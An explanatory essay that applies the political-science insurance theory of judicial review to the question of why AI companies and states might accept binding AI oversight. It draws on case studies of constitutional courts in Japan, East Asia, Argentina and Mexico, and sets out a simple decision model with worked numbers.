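# Why actors expecting to lose power might accept binding AI oversight

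## Why is it puzzling that power-holders accept binding oversight?

In most democracies some body can overrule the government, usually a constitutional court whose judges can strike down laws passed by an elected parliament. Such a court commands no army and raises no taxes. It generally exists because politicians who were then in power wrote it into a constitution, or at least did not stop it from growing, and political scientists have spent several decades asking why they would do that. A leading answer, called insurance theory, is that power-holders accept an independent check because they expect to need protection after they lose power. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar question. A handful of companies and states control the most capable systems, and a body strong enough to stop them would probably need the consent of at least some of them.

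Early democrats mostly did not want a body that could overrule an elected parliament. They saw kings and churches as the threat to liberty, and once parliament had defeated them, there was no obvious reason to limit it. The English jurist Albert Dicey held that Parliament had "the right to make or unmake any law whatever". *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), by the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, traces how that doctrine lost ground. By 2000, drafters of democratic constitutions routinely provided for judicial review, the power of judges to annul laws that conflict with the constitution. Even in Britain, the highest court set aside an act of Parliament in 1991 because it clashed with European law. These changes took real power from legislatures, and many of the politicians involved could have refused them.

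It is also puzzling that politicians leave a court independent after founding it, because they can usually retaliate when its rulings annoy them. In *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003), Keith Whittington writes that the US Congress can impeach judges, create new seats for friendlier ones, let inflation erode judicial pay, cut the courts' budget or narrow the range of cases they may hear. Ferejohn and Kramer, in *Independent Judges, Dependent Judiciary* (2002), explain that federal judges are protected by life tenure, but the judiciary as a whole depends on the elected branches, and judges avoid needless fights with them. Whittington argues that courts survive mostly because these sanctions are imprecise. If Congress cripples the Supreme Court over one ruling, it also gives up later rulings it would have welcomed. An independent court therefore survives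 for as long as officials find it worth keeping or expect to lose too much by attacking it.

### What makes oversight binding

Oversight is binding when the reviewing body can stop or punish an actor, and that actor cannot abolish or overrule the body on its own. The same body can therefore bind some actors more firmly than others. A US president cannot pack the Supreme Court without Congress, so the court binds a president more firmly than it binds a president and Congress acting together. An AI regulator likewise binds the companies under it, which cannot repeal its statute, but the legislative majority that passed the statute may be able to repeal it next year.

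Much of what people call AI oversight does not meet this definition. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but the commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks one risks bad press but no penalty. Advisory bodies are even weaker when the company that appoints them can also dismiss them. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it in early April, after employees objected to one of its members. Contracts can go further by letting an outside group test a model before release, and the testers may learn things that no regulator knows. But if the developer can end the agreement whenever it likes, the testers have no power over it. The European Union's AI Act does meet the definition for companies, because it lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to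 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue, and providers cannot repeal it.

Pledges and advisory councils may still change what companies do, but accepting them is less puzzling because an actor gives up little when it can drop the check later. They also make poor insurance, because whoever holds the power next can drop them too.

### The insurance answer

Suppose that a governing party, the incumbent, expects to lose power in four years to its opponents, the successor. This passing of power is called turnover. Until then, an independent court will limit what the incumbent can do, and the burden of those limits is called the premium. After turnover, the court will limit the successor, which might otherwise reverse the incumbent's laws, put its leaders on trial or rig the next election. This argument for accepting the court appeals to political scientists largely because it does not require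 the incumbent to be public-spirited.

The theory grew out of a somewhat different one, published in 1975 by William Landes and Richard Posner, which treated laws as bargains between politicians and interest groups. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, summarizes their reasoning. An interest group will pay more for a law that is likely to last, and laws last longer when judges enforce the original bargain regardless of what the current legislature prefers. Independent courts therefore benefit politicians immediately by making the laws they sell more valuable. But a later legislature can repeal the law without influencing the judges, and it also sets their salaries and budget.

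Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, focused on elections rather than the sale of laws. By Ginsburg's account, he argued that politicians will want independent courts if they expect elections to continue and think they will probably lose them. If either condition fails, they do better with courts they can manipulate. A party that expects to govern indefinitely doesn't need protection from a successor, and a ruler who expects no further elections has no electoral defeat to insure against.

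Ginsburg then applied this logic to the writing of constitutions and named it the insurance model. The drafters choose the institutions before they fight an election, without knowing who will win. Those who doubt their chances want a forum in which the losing side can challenge the government. Because constitutions are hard to amend, a successor cannot easily abolish the court, which partly answers the objection to Landes and Posner. A court also costs far less money than a second house of the legislature, which might protect the minority in a similar way. This protection helps the parties agree on a constitution, since a party that fears losing may accept a deal with a court that it would have refused without one. Ginsburg developed the argument in a 2003 book, with three East Asian democracies as his cases.

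The two theories are easy to confuse because in both, politicians limit their own power. Landes and Posner argue that politicians do this so that others will trust the deal, whereas Ramseyer and Ginsburg argue that they do it to constrain their successors, and that the limit on their own power is an unwelcome side effect.

### What an incumbent may want to protect

Dixon and Ginsburg (2017), in *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, distinguish three risks that come with losing office, which Dramanda (2025) sets out in *Refining Political Insurance*, a study of Indonesia's constitutional court. An incumbent may fear losing access to power, for instance if its successor would manipulate elections or shut the losers out of politics. It may fear for its policies, which a new majority can reverse. Its leaders may also fear for themselves, because new rulers sometimes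 use the criminal law to take revenge on old ones.

Indonesia is an example of leaders accepting oversight because they feared losing office. In 2001 the country's People's Consultative Assembly removed President Abdurrahman Wahid. His successor, Megawati Soekarnoputri, and her party worried that the same could happen to them. The party proposed a stricter impeachment procedure that included a new constitutional court. The amended constitution allowed impeachment only for violations of law, and the court would rule on whether one had occurred. Megawati's party had come first in the 1999 election, so, as Dramanda points out, the case does not quite fit the standard story of a weakened elite on its way out.

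Dixon and Ginsburg's subject is constitutions, so extending their list to AI is an inference, but each risk has a fairly natural counterpart:

- **Access to power.** A governing party may worry that its successor will use AI for mass surveillance and personalized propaganda, and so never lose again. It could accept an independent body with a veto over such uses, at the price of not using the tools itself.
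- **Policies.** A party that has made safety tests compulsory for powerful AI models may want an independent agency to go on enforcing them after the party has lost its majority.
- **Personal safety.** A minister may fear prosecution on a pretext after leaving office, and an AI system that can comb through years of messages makes pretexts cheap to find. A rule that a court must approve each such search would protect the minister later, and would restrain the minister's own government now.

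Protecting policies can become entrenchment, in which incumbents place allies or favored policies beyond a successor's reach instead of creating a neutral check. An agency full of the outgoing party's friends would also keep the safety tests going. The legal scholar Ran Hirschl thinks many constitutional courts are closer to entrenchment. In Dramanda's summary, Hirschl sees weakening elites who write their preferred values into a constitution and leave a court to guard them, with judges who tend to share the views of the people who appointed them. The incumbent's motive may be nearly the same in both cases, but a neutral body would also rule against its founders. Butt, a scholar of Indonesian law, found no decision in 465 cases about the 2004 elections that favored the elites who had created the court, and took this as evidence against the insurance theory. Dramanda concludes the opposite,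 because impartial election rulings are exactly what a party worried about losing power wants. Dramanda seems right about the logic, but if rulings against the founders count as support for the theory, it needs other evidence of what the founders wanted.

### Other reasons to accept a check

Incumbents may accept binding oversight for reasons that have little to do with defeat. One is to make a promise credible. A government that wants foreign investment has to convince investors that it will not seize their factories later, and a court outside its control makes the promise easier to believe. Ferejohn and Kramer describe judicial independence as a way for a political system to commit itself to a future course of action. Politicians can also leave a divisive question to the judges and blame them when voters complain.

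Public pressure may leave power-holders little choice. Dramanda acknowledges that Indonesia's drive for constitutional democracy came largely from a civil society movement that wanted to prevent a return to authoritarian rule. Some people who design courts also believe in them. Ginsburg notes that many postwar drafters concluded from Europe's experience of elected fascist governments that no institution, however democratic, should be able to suppress basic liberties.

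Whittington adds that a friendly court can correct failures that legislators themselves would regret, because judges see the effects of a law that legislators could only guess at. AI companies also have other motives, including reputation, fear of liability, and the hope that expensive rules will keep smaller competitors out.

These explanations overlap and can rarely be told apart in a single case, but they predict different patterns across many cases. Ginsburg observes that if courts exist mainly to make promises credible, they should be stronger where one party dominates, since the smaller parties need more reassurance before they sign. If courts are insurance, they should be weaker there, because the dominant party expects to keep governing and wants few constraints. By the same reasoning, sincere believers should support a court even when they are sure of winning, and politicians who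 yield to public pressure should lose interest once it ends.

### What "losing power" can mean

The theory best fits a party facing an election because it was developed for that case. The party knows roughly when the vote will be and who would succeed it. It also expects to survive defeat and perhaps return to power, so it could still use the protection it had secured.

A company or its leaders can lose power in several ways, and the protection they would need depends on who takes over. A rival may build better models and take the company's customers. Oversight would then protect the company only if it also bound the rival. Investors or directors may instead replace the people in charge. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though he was back within days. Someone who fears this would want a check inside the company, such as a charter that new leaders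 cannot rewrite. Or the state may take over by nationalizing the company or dictating how it uses its models. Protection would then have to come from courts or laws that bind the government.

The analogy is weakest for states, whose successor would be a foreign challenger. Turnover between states has no fixed date, and no established court above both sides has the means to enforce its rulings. The drafting of the United Nations Charter is a discouraging precedent. Ginsburg recounts that states turned down a Belgian proposal for judicial review, and the great powers among them entrenched their position with permanent vetoes on the Security Council, which left them free of any judge. AI could also make a state's loss final if a challenger gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. A party that loses an election can usually run in the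 next one, but a state in that position might never get another chance at power. It therefore has more reason to want protection, but fewer means of making the challenger respect it.

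## When is protection after defeat worth a limit on power today?

An incumbent that expects to lose power may still have good reason to refuse an independent check. Its opponents might leave it alone, or the limits on its power now might outweigh the protection later. Epperly and Zeng (2025), in *The Demand for Insurance*, separate three quantities an incumbent has to weigh: the chance that it loses power, the harm it would then suffer, and the premium, which is the power it gives up now. They compare footballers in the top leagues with those in lower leagues, who run a similar risk of a career-ending injury. The top players buy far more insurance because they have far more income to lose.

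Epperly and Zeng criticize earlier researchers for measuring the demand for insurance only by the chance of losing power, usually judged by how competitive elections were. On that approach, two parties with the same chance of defeat should want an independent court equally, even if one expects a quiet spell in opposition and the other's leaders expect to go to prison. Epperly and Zeng instead define demand as the chance of losing power multiplied by the harm the incumbent would then suffer. The incumbent weighs this product against the limits the court would place on its power today.

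The complaint applies to most of the literature, but not all of it. Hanssen (2004), in *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?*, had already studied both factors in the American states. The states with the strongest protections for judges were those where party competition was tightest and the parties' platforms were furthest apart. The distance between platforms is a rough measure of harm, since a party loses more of its policies to a rival that disagrees with it more. Epperly (2019), in *The Political Foundations of Judicial Independence in Dictatorship and Democracy*, also considered both the chance of losing and the risks that follow, and argued that those risks are far higher for autocrats.

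### How bad defeat would be

The harm from losing power depends partly on who comes next. A center-right government has less to fear from a centrist coalition than from a united left-wing majority, and less to fear in a country where several institutions must agree before a law changes. These differences are hard to measure, so Epperly and Zeng use the fate of former leaders as a proxy. For each democracy and year, they calculate the share of its leaders since the Second World War who had been imprisoned, exiled or killed after leaving office. In 1970 that share was over 60 percent in Venezuela, 12.5 percent in Costa Rica and zero in India. The share was above zero in 43 percent of all country-years, and in those it averaged about one third.

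To get a single measure of demand for insurance, they add 1 to this share and multiply the result by an index of electoral competition. If two countries both score 0.4 on competition, demand is 0.8 in the one that has punished every former leader and 0.4 in the one that has punished none. Adding the 1 keeps demand above zero in countries that have never punished a former leader, where a leader might still be the first to go to prison. It also means that past punishment can at most double demand, which seems too low a ceiling. A leader who expects exile surely has more than twice as much at stake as one who expects to become an opposition backbencher. They report a strong statistical link between this measure and judicial independence, but the theory does not dictate the scale they chose.

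They treat the premium as constant because they see no good way to measure it. Counting rulings against the government would not work, since some governments are glad to let judges take the blame. They acknowledge, however, that the premium varies. For example, some American Democrats believe that the current federal courts burden left-wing governments more than right-wing ones. A party with that belief sees a high premium and expects little protection in return. Epperly and Zeng suggest that the usual prediction could reverse where parties regard the stakes as existential and think the court has taken a side.

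### How much of the harm the check would prevent

A check is worth nothing to a defeated incumbent if the successor can ignore it. Epperly and Zeng's *Supplemental information for “The Demand for Insurance”* includes a small formal model that partly covers this. A leader can end up in office, out of office and safe, or out of office and punished. The model gives the first outcome a value of 1, the last a value of 0, and the middle one a value *u* somewhere in between. The chance of losing office is *l*, and the chance of punishment after losing it is *r*. An independent court multiplies the chance of punishment by *k*, a number below 1. The leader does better with the court when

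*l* × *r* × (1 − *k*) × *u* > *c*

where *c* is the premium. Take a leader with a 50 percent chance of losing office and a 40 percent chance of punishment afterwards. Suppose the court would remove three-quarters of that second risk (*k* = 0.25) and a safe retirement is worth 0.6. The left side comes to 0.09, so the leader should accept the court if the premium is below 9 percent of the gap between staying in office and being punished.

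The term (1 − *k*) is the share of the danger that the court removes. A fourth quantity, *s*, broadens this to the share of the harm that the check would prevent, allowing for the chance that the successor abolishes, packs or disobeys it. If a court has an even chance of surviving the change of government, and would prevent 40 percent of the harm if it survived, *s* is 0.2.

This matters a good deal outside democracies. *The “Case” for Independent Courts* (Davis 2024) extends insurance theory to autocrats, who may tolerate more independent courts when they see a higher risk of losing office. An autocrat can face a high chance of losing power and can be killed when he does. But if the likely successor is a general who would take power by force, *s* may be close to zero. Epperly and Zeng leave violent removals out of their measure for much the same reason, since law gives little protection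 against people who are already breaking it.

### A two-period rule

The published model covers a single period, so the leader bears the premium once and does not discount the future. The rule below adds a second period and a discount. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature.

An incumbent decides today whether to accept a check. If it accepts, it pays the premium *c* now. In the next period it loses power with probability *p*, and the check then saves it *s* × *L*, where *L* is the harm that an unchecked successor would inflict. With probability 1 − *p* it stays in power and pays the premium again. It multiplies everything in the second period by a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1, which is lower the less it cares about the future. It should accept when

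*d* × *p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + *d* × (1 − *p*) × *c*

The left side is the expected protection and the right side is the expected cost. Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of losing power at which the check is worthwhile:

*p* > *c*(1 + *d*) / [*d*(*sL* + *c*)]

*L* does not include the loss of office itself, which the check cannot prevent. The table shows the result for a premium of 10.

| Case | Harm (*L*) | Share prevented (*s*) | Discount factor (*d*) | Accepts if the chance of losing power is above |
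|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable check | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 0.35 |
| Weak check | 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | about 0.70 |
| Short-sighted incumbent | 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 0.72 |
| Very weak check, enormous harm | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 0.35 |

If the check is reliable, even a party with a 60 percent chance of winning the next election should accept it, because the harm it would avoid is five times the premium. Insurance theory therefore also applies to regimes that are not about to lose power, which makes it less surprising that Megawati's party in Indonesia wanted a constitutional court after coming first in an election.

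When the check prevents only a fifth of the harm, the threshold doubles, and only an incumbent clearly heading for defeat should accept. Two parties that fear their opponents equally and are equally likely to lose can therefore reach opposite decisions because one country's constitution is easier to change than the other's.

The short-sighted incumbent has the reliable check but gives the next period only three-tenths of the weight of this one. The first premium therefore counts in full, while the later protection is discounted. If the check were also weak (*s* = 0.2), the incumbent should refuse even when it is certain to lose, because protection worth 20 next period is worth only 6 to it today, less than the first premium.

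In the last case the check prevents only 5 percent of the harm, yet the threshold is again 0.35. The rule depends only on the product of *s* and *L*, and 5 percent of 1,000 equals half of 100. An incumbent facing a catastrophe can therefore rationally accept a limit on its power in return for very poor protection. But this conclusion is sensitive to small probabilities, which nobody can estimate well. If the check would prevent 1 percent of the harm instead of 5, the incumbent should refuse it even when defeat is certain.

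### Risk aversion and unreliable protection

The rule weighs gains and losses by their average size, but most people who buy insurance will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a disaster. If fear of ruin led the incumbent with the reliable check to count the harm as 200 instead of 100, its threshold would fall from 0.35 to about 0.19. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, accordingly lists risk aversion among the conditions parties must meet for independent courts to last.

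However, greater risk aversion does not always lead people to buy more insurance when the insurance may not pay. Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1987), in *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance*, point out that the worst outcome is then to pay the premium and still suffer the loss. A very cautious buyer worries most about that outcome, and buying more cover makes it worse. In one of their simulations, the buyer faced a 20 percent chance of a loss and the insurer refused one claim in ten. As risk aversion increased, the cover the buyer wanted rose to about 77 percent of the loss and then fell.

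They caution that the effect appeared only at levels of risk aversion well above realistic ones, and that insurers rarely default as often as in their examples, where the chance of non-payment was 10 or 30 percent. The second caution matters less in politics, because a 30 percent chance that a new government would disable a court is quite plausible in a young democracy. The first still applies, so greater fear of defeat probably does make a check more appealing to most incumbents.

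People also seem to dislike unreliable insurance more than standard theory says they should. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay $700 a year for full cover, but the median fell to $500 when the policy had a 1 percent chance of not paying. Standard theory would predict a reduction of about $7. The researchers explain the gap with prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose under risk and holds that they can give small probabilities too much weight. Professional money managers wanted a 25 percent discount in a similar question about an international investment, so expertise did not seem to help much.

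These were hypothetical questions about private money, and party leaders negotiating a constitution have advisers and more time to think. But if they share even part of this aversion, they will value a check that may fail at less than the two-period rule implies. The very weak check in the table would lose the most value. Under the rule it is worth as much as the reliable one, but a politician who hears that it will probably fail may see no point in accepting a limit on power today to get it.

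### Misjudging the odds and discounting the future

Incumbents act on how likely they think defeat is, and their estimate may be far from the true chance. Suppose the incumbent with the reliable check has an even chance of losing power but believes the chance is 20 percent. It will refuse, although accepting would have left it 8 units better off on average. Similarly, according to the chapter *Insurance*, households often under-insure their homes against catastrophes mainly because they underestimate the probability.

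Politicians who have won for decades may be especially prone to underestimating their risk of defeat. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed since 1929. Finkel recounts in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that guests at a PRI dinner party in the 1980s were still discussing their plans for the party's next four six-year presidential terms. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000. The guests' confidence was understandable given the party's record, but it would have made giving up any power for protection after defeat seem wasteful.

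An incumbent can also correctly estimate the odds of defeat and still not care. Finkel notes that a ruling party that considers only the present, and can pass reforms alone, has no reason to strengthen the courts. Discounting also sharply reduces the weight of a distant defeat. A leader who values each year 10 percent less than the year before gives a harm eleven years away about 31 percent of its full weight, which is close to the short-sighted case in the table.

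Leaders and their parties may disagree about whether this protection is worth a limit on power. A president about to retire may care a great deal about prosecution next year and little about whether the party's policies survive for another decade. The party has the opposite priorities if its younger members hope to govern again. The answer therefore depends partly on who makes the decision and which of the harms described earlier the check would prevent.

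### When the premium rises as defeat approaches

Under the rule, the premium is the same whether the incumbent is secure or in trouble. Popova gives a reason to doubt this in *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*: a government that may lose the next election has more use for obedient judges, for instance to keep rival candidates off the ballot. In court disputes over the registration of parliamentary candidates, judges were less independent in Ukraine than in Russia, although Ukraine's politics were more competitive. In *Judges and Politicians*, Popova limits the argument to regimes that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated autocracies.

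The size of the premium can determine whether the incumbent should accept the check. With a 60 percent chance of losing power, the incumbent with the reliable check expects protection worth 27. A premium of 10 has an expected cost of 13.6, so it should accept. If the danger of defeat has pushed the premium up to 20, the expected cost is 27.2, and it should narrowly refuse. The two-period rule and Epperly and Zeng's model both assume that the check does not affect the chance of losing power. This is reasonable for a court that protects retired ministers from trumped-up charges, but not for one that would stop the incumbent from rigging the election. For that court, the premium includes some of the incumbent's chance of staying in office, which may be what it values most.

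### Wanting a check and being able to create one

Even an incumbent that wants a check may no longer have the power to create it. Finkel distinguishes between what political parties want and what they are able to do, and in Mexico the two differed. President Ernesto Zedillo of the PRI proposed a stronger Supreme Court in December 1994, when his party's dominance was already weakening. The change required a constitutional amendment, which under the rule quoted in *A Case of Successful Amendments* needs two-thirds of the members present in Congress and a majority of the state legislatures. The PRI did not have the votes in Congress, so it had to win over the opposition National Action Party (PAN), which demanded a stronger court than Zedillo had proposed.

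A secure incumbent usually has the votes to create a court but sees no need for protection, and by the time it does, it may have lost the votes. Lowering the voting threshold does not solve this. If a bare majority can create a court, a struggling government can act alone, but its successor can abolish the court by the same margin, so *s* falls.

*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) models two political groups that alternate in power at random. Each group has only one chance, when it first takes office, to insulate its policies from the other, for example by tying an agency to rigid procedures. Insulation makes the policies less valuable to the group itself. If that loss is small enough, both groups insulate, and if it is very large, neither does. In between, only the group less likely to return to power insulates. Such insulation can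 be entrenchment as well as a neutral check. In either case, a weak party's best opportunity may come just after an unexpected victory and may be gone by the time the polls turn against it.

An incumbent that bargains for votes can still shape the check to limit its power less while it is in office. The PRI's reform barred the Supreme Court from reviewing the constitutionality of electoral laws, a restriction that a further reform partly lifted in 1996. In the short run, the restriction protected rules that favored the PRI, but it would also have left the party without the Court's protection if a successor had rewritten those rules against it.

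Finkel treats opposition parties as natural supporters of a strong court, because they do not control the government it would restrain. This seems right for parties that expect to stay in opposition for a while or are unsure of their chances. But an opposition that is confident of winning the next election and then governing for a long time has the same reason to refuse a strong court that the PRI had in its dominant years, and it can wait for the government to fall.

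## What do the historical cases show?

Ramseyer originally compared Japan with the United States. After the Second World War, both countries held regular elections and had constitutions that protected judges. American parties took turns in power, whereas the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed Japan without a break from 1955 to 1993. If politicians protect courts because they expect to lose elections, we would expect American politicians not to interfere with their judges and the LDP to keep control of Japan's.

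Ramseyer (2009), in *Predicting Court Outcomes Through Political Preferences*, describes how the LDP did so. Japanese lower-court judges change posts about every three years. A good post might be a chief judgeship in Tokyo, and a bad one a small-town branch office, where judges often live apart from families who stayed in the capital. Some judges also climb the pay scale much faster than others. An administrative office staffed by judges decides postings and pay. It answers to the chief justice, and the cabinet chooses the Supreme Court justices. Between 1983 and 1992 the LDP appointed 26 justices, none younger than 60. Since they had to retire at 70, they had little time to change their politics. A US federal judge who annoys the president, by contrast, keeps the same post and salary.

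Scholars can sometimes predict how American federal judges will vote in politically charged cases from the party of the president who appointed them. Ramseyer treats this as evidence of independence, because judges who feared for their careers would hide their preferences. That seems right, but it also means judges can be independent of the sitting government without being neutral between the parties. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013) summarizes Ramseyer's earlier argument that politicians govern with judges their predecessors chose, and in return their own appointees protect their policies later. This is closer to entrenchment than to a neutral check, although both parties practice it in turn.

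*When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 2001) explains the difference between the countries with the theory of repeated games, which studies how people behave when they expect to deal with each other again. A party that alternates in office with its rival can leave judges alone in the hope that the rival will do the same, but the LDP had no such rival.

Japan offers less evidence about what happens after turnover. The LDP lost office in 1993 after a split, and three prime ministers from other parties followed. Ramseyer found that the justices they appointed did not decide cases differently from the LDP's appointees. But the LDP was back in a governing coalition within a year, so its rivals had little time to turn the courts against it. The LDP's control over the courts is also hard to observe. In *The Japanese Judiciary*, Ramseyer (2019) writes that administrators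 mostly reward good work and that few people who might need political punishment become judges.

### Three constitutional courts in East Asia

*Constitutional Courts in New Democracies* (Ginsburg, 2002) compares courts whose founders had different expectations about the next election. Taiwan's constitution dates from 1947, when the Kuomintang (KMT) still ruled mainland China. Ginsburg recounts that the KMT, the Communists and other parties at first negotiated together, and one proposal was for a fairly powerful court on the American model, open to ordinary citizens. After the Communists withdrew, the KMT could expect to rule alone, and it adopted a weaker court whose members the president would appoint.

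In South Korea, three factions with roughly equal support negotiated a new constitution in 1987, after mass protests against military rule. None of them could be sure of winning the first election. They divided appointments to the constitutional court so that no winner could fill it alone, and they let citizens bring complaints directly, which gave the losers access to it. Mongolia's former communist party was still dominant when the country adopted its constitution in 1992. That constitution also divided the court appointments, but it let parliament reject the court's first ruling on any case.

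| | Taiwan | South Korea | Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the founders | One dominant party | Three evenly matched factions | One dominant party |
| Who appoints the judges | President, with another body's approval | President, legislature and Supreme Court, three each | President, legislature and Supreme Court, three each |
| Direct complaints from citizens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the legislature reject rulings? | No | No | Yes, unless two-thirds of the full court confirm them |

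The design of the Korean and Taiwanese courts fits insurance theory well. Mongolia's fits less well, because a party confident of governing had little reason to let every citizen petition the court. Ginsburg argues that parliament's power to reject the court's rulings protected the dominant party. Foreign models mattered too. The prestige of Germany's constitutional court may explain why South Korea and Mongolia gave judicial review to a single specialized body. Ginsburg's *Confucian Constitutionalism?* argues that borrowing from German and American law strengthened the judges in Korea and Taiwan.

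Taiwan's court was weak for as long as the KMT was secure. After the court tried to restrain the government in the 1950s, the legislature narrowed its jurisdiction. In 1960 the court ruled that the executive should stop administering lower courts, and the executive ignored the ruling for twenty years. The court became bolder as Taiwan democratized and the KMT grew less certain of winning. In 1990 it forced the retirement of National Assembly members who had held their seats since being elected on the mainland in the 1940s. Ginsburg cautions that this ruling is best understood as the court siding with the KMT's rising faction against the old guard. The KMT lost the presidency in 2000, and the court soon embarrassed the new president by preventing his government from halting construction of a nuclear power plant.

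Korea's court did less to protect those who might have expected its help. Roh Tae-woo, a former general from the outgoing regime, won the first presidential election under the new constitution. His successor, Kim Young-sam, at first left him alone but later backed a law allowing his prosecution. The court let prosecutors proceed against Roh and his predecessor, Chun Doo-hwan, over the 1980 massacre of protesters at Kwangju. Both men were convicted and then pardoned in December 1997. The party that had governed until early 1998 then sued to stop the new president from installing an "acting" prime minister without the legislature's approval. The court dismissed the case because individual legislators had no right to bring it.

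These rulings suggest that the Korean court was neutral, but they also show that a neutral court may do little for a particular loser. Another difficulty for the insurance explanation is that most observers in 1987 did not expect the court to matter, because judicial review had never restrained a Korean government. If the three factions shared that view, they may have accepted the court because it looked harmless.

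In Mongolia the former communists, who had founded the constitutional court, lost the 1996 election. The court then ruled that members of parliament could not also serve in the cabinet, so the winners could not form a government from their own legislators. The dispute lasted until 2001, when the court backed down after the former communists had returned with an overwhelming majority. The court had obstructed its founders' rivals, but the dispute also weakened much of the authority it would have needed to protect any party later.

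### Argentina: one promise, two expectations

Argentina is the most informative case, because the same party promised a reform when it expected to keep power and carried it out when it expected to lose. Finkel (2004), in *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*, distinguishes initiating a reform, which means writing it into the constitution, from implementing it, which means passing the laws that put it into effect. A ruling party can benefit immediately from initiating a reform, but the new judges cannot restrain the party until the reform is implemented.

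Carlos Menem, a Peronist, became president of Argentina in 1989. The Supreme Court had ruled against the previous government, led by the Radical Party, in 47 percent of cases during that government's last two years. In 1990, Menem had Congress enlarge the Court from five justices to nine. Two justices resigned in protest, which let him choose six of the nine, and important cases then tended to go his way by six votes to three.

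Menem next wanted a second consecutive term, which the constitution prohibited. Amending it required two-thirds of both houses of Congress, so he needed the Radicals' votes. Their leader, Raúl Alfonsín, reportedly expected that if they refused, a stand-in for Menem would win in 1995 and Menem would return in 2001. The Peronists might then govern until 2007. It seemed better to let Menem run for one more term, shortened from six years to four, in exchange for some checks on him.

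The Radicals obtained two promises about judges. Under an informal deal, three sitting justices would leave and their replacements would give the Radicals' side a five-to-four majority. The 1994 constitution also created a National Judicial Council to draw up shortlists for lower-court judgeships and investigate misconduct, and it required a two-thirds Senate vote for new Supreme Court justices. The Council was supposed to start work by August 1995, but the constitution left its exact membership to a later law.

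After Menem won the 1995 election, he had little reason to keep his side of the deal. One of the three justices had stayed past his announced departure date. When that justice resigned in November, Menem nominated Adolfo Vázquez, who explained his selection by saying, "Because I am a friend of Menem's." The Peronists rushed the confirmation through the Senate days before newly elected senators arrived and ended their two-thirds majority. Menem therefore kept a majority on the Court.

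Menem also delayed the Council. In 1996 the Senate passed a government bill for a Council of 23 members, 13 of whom would have voted with the president, but the bill met strong opposition in the lower house. The government then froze the matter, although 21 judgeships were vacant and only the Council could propose candidates for them. International Monetary Fund officials complained about the delay during loan talks in July 1997. Menem called a meeting but still did not create the Council, and the Fund imposed no penalty.

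In October 1997 the Peronists lost the midterm elections to the Alliance, a coalition of the Radicals and a center-left group, by 36.2 percent to 45.7 percent. A similar midterm defeat in 1987 had preceded the Radicals' loss of the presidency. Within two months, Congress passed the Alliance's bill for a Council of 20 members that no party could control. The Peronists could have used their Senate majority to block it. Finkel concludes that Menem let it pass because he now expected his party to need protection from the next government.

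The timing is good evidence that expected defeat mattered, but the election also changed Menem's other incentives. The Alliance now controlled the lower house, so he could no longer hope for a Council filled with his supporters. The Alliance had also campaigned on judicial reform, and blocking its bill might have cost the Peronists more votes.

Menem also gave up almost no power himself. The Council's members did not take office until November 1998, and the first judges it selected could not reach the bench before the end of 1999, when his term was due to finish. Argentina is therefore an example of an incumbent accepting a check on its successor, but it is much weaker evidence that an incumbent will accept a limit on itself.

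Meanwhile, Menem never gave up the packed Supreme Court. Finkel notes that it could defend his policies after he left office and protect him from investigation. The Alliance won the presidency in 1999, and in June 2001 a judge placed Menem under house arrest in a case about illegal arms sales. That November the Supreme Court, where his appointees still had a majority, threw out the central charge, and he went free. The loyal court had protected him more directly than an impartial Council was likely to, which counts against the expectation that a frightened incumbent will prefer neutral bodies.

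Finkel finds a similar delay in Peru. President Alberto Fujimori needed voters to approve a constitution that would let him run again in 1995, so in 1993 he agreed to include a constitutional court and a strong judicial council. After his re-election he disabled both. Congress restored them only after a corruption scandal led him to announce his resignation in 2000. His opponents were gaining control of Congress by then, so the restoration may have resulted more from their growing power than from his party's wish to protect itself after losing office.

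### Mexico: paying before the defeat

Mexico's PRI accepted a stronger Supreme Court in December 1994, six years before it lost the presidency. Its official share of the presidential vote had fallen from 71 percent in 1982 to just under 49 percent in 1994. The reform dismissed all 26 justices and created a court of 11. The new court could annul a law for everyone, whereas the old one could only exempt the person who had sued. It could also settle disputes between the federal government, states and cities.

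The details that Finkel describes suggest that the PRI was trying to limit how much the court could constrain it while it was still in power. The court needed eight of its eleven votes to annul a law. Legislators had only 30 days to challenge a new law, so they could not use this procedure against anything the PRI had passed in earlier decades. In disputes between governments, a ruling could annul a law for everyone only if a higher level of government had challenged a lower one. The PRI held the federal government and was losing states and cities, so it could use the court against opposition governors immediately. The reform was partly a response to defeats that had already happened.

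The opposition PAN, whose votes the PRI needed, made it easier for legislators to bring challenges to the court. President Zedillo had proposed requiring 45 percent of a legislature's members to sign a challenge. The PAN got this reduced to 33 percent, about the share of seats it held in many northern states.

The court ruled against the PRI's interests while the party was still in office. In 1998 the justices unanimously struck down an electoral law in the state of Quintana Roo that would have given the PRI a majority of seats even if it won less than 40 percent of the vote. In August 2000, shortly before Zedillo left office, they ordered him to give Congress bank records that might reveal illegal funding of PRI campaigns, including his own, and he complied.

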